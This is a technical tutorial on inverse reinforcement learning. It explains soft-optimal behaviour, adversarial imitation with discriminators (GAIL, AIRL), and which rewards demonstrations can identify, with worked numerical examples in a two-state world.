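# Recovering reward functions from learned discriminators: what inverse reinforcement learning can identify, and how to reuse it

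## Background: rewards, soft-optimal behaviour and adversarial imitation

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a numerical score for what happens at each step, and an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour of a person or existing controller that already performs well, and infers which reward that behaviour serves. One family of methods, adversarial imitation, trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learner's, while the learner trains to make the two indistinguishable. Under some conditions, one can then recover a reward from the classifier and train new policies on it.

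### The inverse problem

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. An agent that follows π produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and its aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards:

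E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate reward. The reward function may depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the whole transition (s, a, s'), where s' is the next state.

In the inverse problem, the reward r is unknown. The data are demonstrations, which record the states an expert visited and the actions it took there, but not the rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that many different reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

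The simplest alternative to learning a reward is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the state. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) ask why a learner that only aims to act like the expert should learn a reward, since doing so takes a lot of computation and the reward does not tell the learner how to act. Learning a reward is hard to justify for imitation in a fixed environment. However, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) give two uses for a reward that a copied policy serves badly: optimising the same goal again in a new environment, and inferring what an agent intends.

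Economists have wanted the same thing for longer. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of the Danish car market. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over time, so there is no record of how Danes behave under a low tax. The study estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

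Ng and Russell call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). This is true of the right reward, but because of degeneracy, a method may return a different reward that fits the demonstrations equally well. Such a reward can fail in a new environment, just as a copied policy can.

### Soft-optimal behaviour

An agent that maximises reward alone always takes the best action in each state, which is unique except for ties. Real demonstrators are less consistent. A model that assumes strict optimality gives probability zero to any demonstration containing a single mistake, so it is unsuitable for statistical inference. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) provided the model that most later work uses. In its reward form, the agent maximises reward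 plus an entropy bonus at each step. The entropy of a policy in state s is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely.

The policy that results has a short formula, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted reward and entropy that the agent expects from then on. In state s the agent must choose probabilities q(a) that maximise

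Σ q(a) Q(s, a) − Σ q(a) log q(a).

Add a multiplier η to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to each q(a) to zero. This gives Q(s, a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0. So log q(a) equals Q(s, a) minus something that is the same for every action, which makes q(a) proportional to exp Q(s, a). The normalising constant is the sum of exp Q(s, a) over actions. Call its logarithm V(s). Then Q(s, a) − log q(a) = V(s) for every action, and putting that back into the objective shows that the maximum itself is V(s). The quantity that normalises the probabilities is therefore also the value of being in the state. Collecting the pieces:

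Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) = exp A(s, a)

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations. V is the soft value, Q is the soft action value, and A = Q − V is the soft advantage, which by the third line equals the log-probability of the action. "Soft" refers to the log-sum-exp in the second line, a smooth replacement for the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. It exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that applying the equations once to any two candidate Q functions shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times its previous value. The equations therefore have exactly one solution, and applying them repeatedly converges to it from any starting point.

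These formulas give entropy a weight of 1. An agent with entropy weight α and reward r behaves exactly like one with weight 1 and reward r/α, so fixing the weight sets the scale of the recovered reward.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the entropy bonus as a way to treat an expert's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the value it loses, so small mistakes are common. This model does not fit an expert who misjudges the same thing every time, and the method would treat the misjudgement as a preference. Kang shows that the dynamic discrete choice models of econometrics can produce the same behaviour. In these models, the agent always takes the best option, but each option carries a private random shock that the observer cannot see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution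 with unit scale and mean zero, the equations for Q and π are the same as those with the entropy bonus. No number of demonstrations can therefore distinguish an agent that values randomness from one with hidden, fluctuating tastes.

The word "causal" also matters when the dynamics are random. It means that the entropy of each action is conditional only on what the agent has seen by the time it acts. An earlier formulation scored whole trajectories by their total reward, and Gleave and Toyer show how this can fail in a random environment. Their agent can take a sure path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The trajectory model treats the good outcome as something the agent can choose for a fixed penalty of log 2. With a small enough discount factor, it therefore predicts the shortcut, although the sure path always has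 the higher expected return.

### A two-state example

A very small world makes these quantities concrete. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which do what their names suggest with certainty. The discount factor is 0.5. The reward depends only on the present state: r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1. (The letter A is unfortunately both a state and the usual symbol for the advantage. With a state and an action in brackets after it, it means the advantage.)

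From either state the agent can reach either state next, so the two values differ only by the reward on the spot, and V(B) = V(A) + 1. The soft Bellman equation for A is then

V(A) = log( exp(0.5 V(A)) + exp(0.5 V(A) + 0.5) ) = 0.5 V(A) + log(1 + exp 0.5).

Solving gives V(A) = 2 log(1 + exp 0.5) = 1.948, and so V(B) = 2.948. Iterating from zero instead gives 0.693, 1.321 and 1.634 for V(A) on the first three passes, with the error halving each time, as expected from a contraction factor of 0.5.

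| State | Action | Next state | Q | Advantage, Q − V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0.974 | −0.974 | 0.378 |
| A | switch | B | 1.474 | −0.474 | 0.622 |
| B | stay | B | 2.474 | −0.474 | 0.622 |
| B | switch | A | 1.974 | −0.974 | 0.378 |

The soft-optimal expert moves to B, or remains there, with probability 0.622 from either state. The entropy bonus keeps this preference weak, even though B is the only state with a reward. Of state A's value of 1.948, 0.622 is expected reward and 1.326 is entropy. An agent without the bonus would always choose B, whether the reward there was 1 or 100. The soft-optimal expert's probability of choosing B depends on the size of the reward, so it would rise to 0.731 if the reward were 2.

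The same world shows why recovering a reward is useful. Suppose someone swaps the controls, so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it where it is. A learner that copied the expert's action probabilities will land in B with probability 0.378, so it will spend more time in the state that gives no reward. A learner that has the reward can solve the soft Bellman equations again for the new controls, which brings the probability of landing in B back to 0.622.

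### Training against a discriminator

Early inverse reinforcement learning was slow because it had to solve those equations again for every candidate reward. The adversarial alternative came from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator D assigns each sample x a probability D(x) that it came from the real data rather than the generator. The discriminator minimises cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is −log D(x) averaged over real samples plus −log(1 − D(x)) averaged over generated ones. The generator learns to make D(x) high on its own samples.

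For imitation, the expert's demonstrations take the place of the real images and the learner's policy takes the place of the generator. In each round of training, the learner runs its current policy in the environment and records the state–action pairs. The discriminator then takes one or more gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss, with label 1 for the expert's pairs and label 0 for the learner's. Finally, the learner takes a step of ordinary reinforcement learning, with some increasing function of D as its reward, because it generally can't differentiate through the environment as it could through a neural network. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, has this form but reverses the labels, so that D is high for the learner. D in their formulas therefore corresponds to 1 − D here.

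Goodfellow and colleagues worked out what the discriminator converges to if the generator holds still. Take one sample x, to which the expert gives probability p_expert and the learner p_learner. Its contribution to the loss is smallest when p_expert log D + p_learner log(1 − D) is largest. The derivative with respect to D is p_expert/D − p_learner/(1 − D), which vanishes at

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_learner).

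The ratio D/(1 − D) is then p_expert/p_learner, and its logarithm, log D − log(1 − D), is the discriminator's logit. A well-trained discriminator therefore estimates how much more likely the expert is than the learner to produce a given piece of behaviour, and any reward read from it has to come from this ratio. The result assumes that the discriminator can take any value at any point and is trained to its optimum. It also leaves D undefined wherever neither the expert nor the learner goes, which is a problem for using the output in new situations.

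What the probabilities refer to depends on the discriminator's input. In GAIL the input is a state-action pair, and the relevant distribution is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair. A plain discriminator's output therefore mixes how often the expert visits a state with what the expert does there. In the two-state world, suppose the learner is a beginner that picks each action half the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, the frequencies here are undiscounted and taken over a long run. The beginner spends a quarter of its time on each of the four pairs. The expert spends 0.387 of its time staying in B, 0.143 staying in A, and 0.235 on each kind of switch. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.608 for staying in B, 0.363 for staying in A, and 0.485 for both switches. The expert prefers to switch in A and to stay in B, but the two switches get the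 same score because the expert is in A less often.

As the learner improves, even these differences fade. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the game reaches its optimum when the generated distribution equals the real one, at which point D is 1/2 everywhere. This is the desired result when the goal is only to learn a policy. Ho and Ermon show that, apart from an optional entropy term, their objective is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is zero only when the measures match, and since each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, matching it means matching the expert. They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state–action pairs each. On the harder tasks, the learner almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset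 size tested, while behavioural cloning never got past 60%. Cloning did better on one task, a reaching arm. Ho and Ermon attribute cloning's usual weakness to compounding error: a small mistake takes the learner into states the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes larger ones. The optimum is a problem when the goal is to recover a reward, however, because a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every state and action is unsuitable as a reward, as Fu and colleagues point out.

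The methods that try to get round this draw on both lines of work. Ng and Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 2000 and used heuristics to choose among the competing rewards. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used rewards linear in known features to learn a task from an expert. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) put a probability distribution over the expert's decisions and applied it to driving and route choice, and a causal version in 2010 extended the idea to random dynamics. GAIL introduced the discriminator in June 2016. That November, *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) considered a discriminator that contains the learner's own known probabilities,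 so that only the expert's remain to be learned. It proved that adversarial training with such a discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing sample-based algorithm for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The result was theoretical and concerned whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented it in 2017, it learned very poorly, which they attributed to the high variance of estimates over whole trajectories. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), applies the discriminator to single steps instead. It splits the function inside the discriminator into a reward and a potential-shaping term of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

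## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about a reward

The shaping term in AIRL comes from older work on helping agents learn faster. Designers can add bonuses to a reward to guide an agent along the way, but this risks changing what the agent finally learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus avoids this risk. If Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, then adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s' leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the dynamics. This makes it harder to work back from behaviour to reward, because two rewards that differ by such a term produce the same expert.

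### Why shaping leaves no trace

Add up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except Φ(s₀) appears twice with opposite signs, so all trajectories that start in s₀ lose the same amount, regardless of the actions taken.

The result also holds for soft-optimal experts, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove. Let Q and V solve the soft Bellman equations for a reward r, and let r' be the shaped reward. As a trial solution for r', take Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting the same number from every action's Q in a state subtracts that number from the log-sum-exp as well, so V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Now put V' into the right-hand side of the equation for Q':

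r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s') − Φ(s')] = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')] − Φ(s) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The trial solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations, which have only one solution, so shaping lowers both Q and V by Φ(s). The soft advantage A = Q − V therefore stays the same. The policy also stays the same, because the advantage is the log-probability of the action.

In the two-state world, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2. The original reward was 1 for each step that begins in B and 0 for each step that begins in A. After shaping, the reward is 1 for moving from A to B, 0 for staying in either state, and −1 for leaving B. The soft-optimal agent still ends each step in B with probability 0.622, the same as before shaping, although someone who saw only the shaped reward would conclude that the agent likes arriving in B and is indifferent to being there.

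### Every reward that fits a policy

Shaping supplies some of the rewards that an observer cannot tell apart. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found all of them, for rewards that depend on the state and action. They suppose that the observer already knows the expert's policy exactly, along with the dynamics, the discount factor and the entropy weight, and that the expert gives every action some probability. Pick any function v of the state. There is then exactly one reward for which the observed policy is soft-optimal and v is its soft value. With an entropy weight of 1, that reward is

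f(s, a) = log π(a|s) − γE[v(s')] + v(s).

At most one reward f can have a given policy π and value v. Any such f satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − v(s), where Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[v(s')], so f(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]. Conversely, the f defined by this formula always has policy π and value v. For this f, f(s, a) + γE[v(s')] = log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the probabilities π(a|s) sum to 1, the log-sum-exp of this expression over actions is v(s). So v solves the soft Bellman equations for f, and the corresponding policy is π.

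Cao and colleagues explain the size of the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on state and action consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, the values of v in each state. For example, a grid of 100 squares with five actions has 500 unknown rewards. Knowing the policy exactly gives 400 independent constraints on them, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom.

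In the two-state world, a reward function has four values, but the expert's policy has only two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free. The table gives three of the reward functions that fit the expert perfectly.

| State | Action | v = 0 | v = the true V | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | −0.974 | 0 | −0.974 |
| A | switch | −0.474 | 0 | −2.474 |
| B | stay | −0.474 | 1 | 1.526 |
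| B | switch | −0.974 | 1 | 3.026 |

The middle column gives the true reward. For switching in A, for example, the sum is −0.474 − 0.5 × 2.948 + 1.948 = 0. In the last column, the reward for leaving B is about twice the reward for staying, but the agent stays with probability 0.622 because, under this reward, B has a value of 4 and A has a value of 0.

With v = 0, the formula returns log π, so every policy is soft-optimal for the reward given by its own logarithm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the myopic reward because the agent's future is always worth zero, so it has no need to look ahead. They prove that fitting a policy to demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning, is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning restricted to rewards of this form. Taking the logarithm of a cloned policy therefore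 gives a reward that fits the demonstrations, but it is rarely the reward the user wanted to recover.

Every column in the table is log π plus a shaping term, with Φ = −v. Conversely, shaping the true reward with Φ = V gives the soft advantage. Demonstrations therefore fully determine the soft advantage but contain no information about the soft value. Cao and colleagues attribute this ambiguity to Q, which adds the immediate reward to the value of the states that follow. The policy depends only on differences in Q between actions, and those differences don't show how much comes from each part.

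### Constants, scale and next states

Adding the same constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping. If Φ has the value k everywhere, the shaping term is (γ − 1)k, which equals c when k = −c/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.5, adding 1 to every reward corresponds to Φ = −2 and raises every soft value by 2. Cao and colleagues note that only direct observation of a reward or a value in at least one state could determine the constant. The constant doesn't affect behavior if the agent acts forever, but it can if episodes end.

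Shaping cannot rescale a reward, so scale is a separate ambiguity. Assuming a value for the entropy weight fixes the scale. If the weight is unknown, demonstrations leave a positive scale factor undetermined, in addition to the other ambiguities.

A further ambiguity appears when the reward may depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching B and 0 for reaching A averages 0.5, and so does a reward of 101 for reaching B and −100 for reaching A. The agent maximises an expected sum, so it treats the two alike. Skalse and colleagues use the term S'-redistribution for any change to the rewards of individual next states that keeps their average the same for each state and action. Such a change can also give any reward to a transition that never happens, since that transition has no weight in the average. They prove that, when the entropy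 weight is known, a soft-optimal policy determines a reward that may depend on the next state up to shaping and S'-redistribution.

Assuming that the reward ignores the next state rules out redistribution, but shaping is harder to exclude. When the dynamics are deterministic, as in the two-state world, the state and action determine the next state, so a reward that depends on state and action can absorb any shaping term. Assuming that the reward depends on the state alone would remove more of the ambiguity, and in the two-state world it leaves only a constant.

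### States the expert never reaches

So far the observer has known the whole policy. Real demonstrations are trajectories, which contain no information about what the expert would do in states it never visits. If the two-state world had a third state that no action led to, the demonstrations would not constrain that state's reward at all.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the exact condition for tasks with a fixed number of steps T, no discounting, rewards that may differ from step to step, and finite or continuous states and actions. Two rewards produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when their difference is the sum of two parts. One part is a shaping term, ψₜ(s) − E[ψₜ₊₁(s')], where ψ is zero after the last step. The other is any function that is zero except on a set of state–action pairs that the expert has probability zero of visiting. Which sets these are does not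 depend on the expert's reward, because a soft-optimal policy gives some probability to every action, so the starting states and the dynamics alone determine where it can go.

This theorem assumes unlimited data. An action with a soft advantage of −20 has a probability of about two in a billion, so no realistic set of demonstrations will include it. The region the data don't cover is therefore larger in practice than in the theorem.

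Many methods restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features. For these methods, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test of whether demonstrations can reveal a given change in the weights. The test treats the change as a reward in its own right and computes its ordinary advantage, without entropy, under the expert's policy. The change is undetectable exactly when this advantage is zero at every state-action pair the expert visits. For example, demonstrations cannot reveal the weight on a feature that has the same value everywhere. More demonstrations improve the estimate only in detectable directions of change. When every direction is detectable, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of trajectories, measured in a norm that counts each direction by how strongly the data constrain it.

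A deadline can help identify the reward if the reward does not change over time. In the two-state world, suppose the expert starts in A, makes exactly two moves, and gains nothing afterwards. Future rewards cannot affect the last move, so the expert's choosing each action with probability 0.5 shows that the reward does not depend on the action. On the first move, the expert goes to B with probability 0.622, so the log-probabilities of the two actions differ by 0.5. With a discount of 0.5, the reward in B must exceed the reward in A by 1. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a time-limited expert reveals an unchanging reward up to a constant, provided the final reward is known and the paths through the states are sufficiently varied. The observer has to see how the policy changes as the deadline approaches, which takes many short trajectories.

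### When a harmless ambiguity starts to matter

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues formalize this by grouping rewards in two separate ways, by the data they would generate and by the answer they would give in the intended application. The ambiguity is harmless when any two rewards that would generate the same data would also give the same answer.

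A soft-optimal expert's behavior reveals more than enough about the reward for retraining in the same environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and a positive factor. Every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert therefore ranks all policies correctly, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor don't change.

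If we swap the effects of "stay" and "switch" again and retrain on each reward in the table, the agent trained on the true reward still goes to B with probability 0.622. With the myopic reward log π, the probability is 0.378, the same as for a copied policy. Under any dynamics, the log-sum-exp of log π is zero in every state, so training on log π recovers π. With the reward in the last column, the probability is 0.971. In general, if d = v(B) − v(A), the probability is 1/(1 + exp(0.5 − d)), which takes every value between 0 and 1 as d varies. Demonstrations that fully determine the expert's behaviour under the old dynamics therefore do not constrain the prediction under the new ones.

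This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, which holds for any dynamics if the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The term then changes with the dynamics and still cancels. The rewards in the table instead attach the term to the action, using the next state that the action led to in the old world. After the swap, the reward for "switch" in A still includes the shaping term for arriving in B, although the agent stays in A. The demonstrations cannot show which form is correct, because the two forms always agreed in the old world.

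Letting the reward depend on the next state brings back the other ambiguity. Each of the four transitions in the swapped world, such as ending up in B after choosing "stay" in A, was impossible in the original one, so redistribution allows it any reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that far smaller changes have the same effect. If the new dynamics differ at all from the old for some state and action, then for any expected value we choose, some reward fits the demonstrations and has that expected value there under the new dynamics. The proof solves two equations, one for the expected value under the old dynamics and one for the expected value under the new, which always have a solution when the two sets of probabilities differ.

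However, the theorem puts no bound on rewards, and a small change in dynamics does serious damage only if the rewards are enormous. The earlier action led to A or B with equal probability and had an average reward of 0.5. If the chance of reaching B rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the new average is −10 only if the reward is 525.5 for reaching A and −524.5 for reaching B. A method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to return these values. This makes the result less alarming for slight changes, but success in those cases depends on which rewards the method favours rather than on the demonstrations.

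Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because a shaping term that cancels under one discount does not cancel under another. Suppose the true two-state reward is shaped with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5, using the original discount of 0.5 and the state actually reached. An agent with a discount of 0.9 then moves to B with probability 0.25, compared with 0.711 under the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if actions affect where the agent goes, no change of discount, however small, is safe in general. Here too, the worst case requires large values. If the discount rises only to 0.51, the potential of B has to exceed 51 before the agent prefers A.

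### An expert who makes no mistakes

Demonstrations from a perfect expert are the best source for learning what to do, but they reveal much less about the reward than demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert. They show only which actions are best, so a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for all others fits any expert with a single best action in each state.

Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of rewards that fit a perfect expert's behavior. Any function Ψ of the state can serve as the value. For each optimal action, the expected reward plus γE[Ψ(s')] must equal Ψ(s), and for every other action it must be smaller. Cao and colleagues' formula has an equation for every action, but most of these are inequalities here. In the two-state world, a perfect expert always goes to B. The rewards for the two actions it takes follow from Ψ, while each of the other two has only an upper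 limit. This leaves all four numbers free within limits, whereas the soft-optimal expert left only two free.

In a world with one state and three actions, a perfect expert always picks the first action, so its choices don't reveal whether it would prefer the second to the third. If a soft-optimal expert picks them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its choices show that the second action is better than the third and that their rewards differ by log 2, or 0.69. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions, a perfect expert's behavior doesn't determine the ranking of all policies, except for special rewards.

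Even this assumes that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without this assumption, an action the expert never takes might be just as good as the ones it does. The reward of zero everywhere, which Ng and Russell worried about in 2000, then fits the demonstrations again.

When the reward is large enough, a soft-optimal expert behaves almost exactly like a perfect one. If the reward in B were 100, the soft-optimal expert would choose A with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². An observer could in theory still work out the size of the reward from the expert's policy, but in practice would see a perfect expert.

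### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these results assume that the observer correctly models how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate study which modelling errors still let the observer recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly in the original environment. For a soft-optimal model, the only such error is a wrong entropy weight, which rescales the reward.

Mistaking one kind of noisy expert for another can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. One common model, the Boltzmann-rational agent, picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βA*), where A* is the ordinary advantage under optimal play and β sets how consistent the agent is. Its policy leaves exactly the same ambiguity about the reward as a soft-optimal policy, but the two agents can behave differently under the same reward. A soft-optimal agent counts future entropy as a benefit,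 so it may prefer an option worth 0.9 that leads to a state with ten equally good actions over an option worth 1 that leads to a state with only one. An observer who took this agent for Boltzmann-rational would wrongly infer that the 0.9 option had the higher reward.

Errors about the dynamics or the discount factor are not tolerable either. Skalse and Abate show that making them smaller does not guarantee a smaller error in the reward. They find this surprising for the discount, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. The guarantee fails for the worst rewards that fit the demonstrations, but the error in a particular case can be much less serious. For example, if an observer of the two-state expert knows that the reward depends only on the state but assumes a discount of 0.9 when the true one is 0.5, the estimated gap between B and A is 0.556 instead of 1, which is only an error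 of scale.

Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong reward. The argument relies on rewards close to zero. An expert with a reward of 0.001 in B goes there with probability 0.500125, and one with a reward of −0.001 does so with probability 0.499875, so experts with opposite preferences have almost identical policies. They acknowledge that experts who care so little are unlikely, so this result is a weaker objection to the method than the ones about dynamics and discounting.

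The expert may not discount exponentially. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight such as 1/(1 + t), fits people's behaviour better. Shaping relies on exponential discounting to leave behaviour unchanged, because the potentials cancel only if each step's weight is γ times the one before. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and γ = 0.5, the potential of the state after one step still cancels, but that of the state after two steps has a weight of 0.5 × 1/2 − 1/3 = −1/12. A shaping term could then change what such an agent does, so a different set of rewards fits its behaviour.

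The soft Bellman equations also no longer describe the agent, because it does not carry out its plans. Offered a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later, it values these at 1 and 0.75 and takes the smaller reward. Five steps earlier, it would have valued them at 0.167 and 0.214 and planned to wait. No fixed γ produces this reversal, so a method that assumes a fixed γ has to attribute the reversal to the reward. Skalse and Abate leave for future work the question of what a hyperbolic expert's behaviour can identify.

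## From the discriminator's logit to a reward

Demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert determine the log-probability of each action but not the value of each state. A discriminator trained on those demonstrations has no other information about the expert's reward, and it often retains less than they contain. How much we can recover from the discriminator depends on its form and on how well the learner imitates the expert when training stops.

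### A free-form discriminator

GAIL's discriminator can output any probability for any state–action pair. Its optimal logit, the log-ratio of the expert's and the learner's probabilities for the pair, has one part for how often each visits the state and one for what each does there. Let d(s) be the frequency of visits to state s. Writing d_E and π_E for the expert and d_π and π for the learner,

logit(s, a) = log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) ) + log( π_E(a|s) / π(a|s) ).

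This assumes that the classifier trains on equal numbers of expert and learner samples. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) shows that unequal numbers add a constant to the logit, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of expert to learner samples. Three learner samples for every expert sample would lower the logit by log 3, about 1.10, everywhere.

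Both terms compare the expert with one learner, so the logit changes whenever the learner changes, even though the expert's reward stays the same. The table gives the optimal logit in the two-state world for three learners, which move to B with probability 0.5, 0.679 and 0.622 from either state. As before, the visit frequencies are undiscounted.

| Move | Learner at 0.5 | Learner at 0.679 | Learner at 0.622 |
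|---|---|---|---|
| B to B | 0.438 | −0.174 | 0 |
| A to B | −0.062 | 0.076 | 0 |
| B to A | −0.062 | 0.076 | 0 |
| A to A | −0.562 | 0.326 | 0 |

The learner at 0.679 goes to B slightly more often than the expert does, so its discriminator gives the highest score to staying in A, the expert's rarest move. That score is the right correction for this learner but would be a bad reward for training any other agent. The learner at 0.622 matches the expert, so both ratios are 1 and the logit is zero everywhere. A new agent trained on that logit with an entropy bonus would choose its actions at random.

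GAIL's discriminator doesn't provide a reward worth saving at any point in training. Before imitation succeeds, the logit describes the learner's current mistakes, and afterwards it contains no information. Finn and colleagues made a similar point in 2016, arguing that users can't recover the cost because it stays implicit in the discriminator, so they discard the discriminator and keep the policy.

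### Whole trajectories

The ratio of two distributions does not determine either of them. If we already know one, though, the ratio gives us the other. The learner's policy usually outputs its own action probabilities, which is why Finn and colleagues could put them into the discriminator. For a whole trajectory τ, which the learner produces with probability q(τ), their discriminator is

D(τ) = exp f(τ) / ( exp f(τ) + q(τ) ), with logit f(τ) − log q(τ).

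At the optimum, exp f(τ) equals the expert's probability of producing τ, whatever the learner does. Finn and colleagues expected this independence to make training more stable.

Finn and colleagues write f(τ) as R(τ) − log Z, where R(τ) is the sum of the learned rewards along the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp R over all possible trajectories. Dividing by Z makes the trajectory probabilities add up to one. Summing over all trajectories is infeasible in a large environment, but log Z is a single number that the discriminator can learn as the bias of its last layer. They prove that the value that minimises the discriminator's loss is an importance-sampling estimate of Z, an average over sampled trajectories with weights that correct for how they were sampled.

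For example, suppose the two-state expert starts in A and makes two moves, without discounting, and collects the reward of the state where each move begins. Two of the four trajectories make the second move from B and return 1, while the other two return 0. Then Z = 2e + 2 = 7.437 and log Z = 2.006. So f, the return minus log Z, is −1.006 for the trajectories that return 1 and −2.006 for the others. Exponentiating f gives the expert's probability of each trajectory, 0.366 or 0.134. Log Z is also the soft value of the starting state.

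With random dynamics, f(τ) is no longer exactly the return plus a constant. The environment's probabilities appear in both the expert's and the learner's probability of producing τ, so they cancel from the ratio. This leaves f(τ) equal to the sum of the expert's log-probabilities for its actions, which is the sum of its soft advantages. Unlike the return, this sum doesn't increase when an action happens to lead somewhere better than average, because the expert's probability of choosing the action stays the same.

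Fu and colleagues' implementation of the whole-trajectory method solved only the simplest of four simulated control tasks. Each algorithm received 50 demonstrations, and the scores are averages over five runs. On a four-legged "ant", the whole-trajectory method scored 461, against 1,239 for AIRL, 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. On a swimming task it scored −10.6, about the same as random actions (−11.5), while AIRL scored 139. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator over trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor learning signal.

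The two-state world suggests why. On single steps, the best discriminator between the expert and a coin-flipping beginner gives outputs only between 0.36 and 0.61. Over 1,000 steps the small differences add up. The logit averages about +30 for the expert's trajectories and −31 for the beginner's, with a standard deviation of about 8, so a classifier can be right almost every time. The classifier also has only 50 expert trajectories to learn from, each of them very long. A large network can separate these from the learner's by some incidental feature, and its loss then approaches zero long before f resembles a return.

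### Single steps

AIRL applies the same idea to one state–action pair at a time:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) ).

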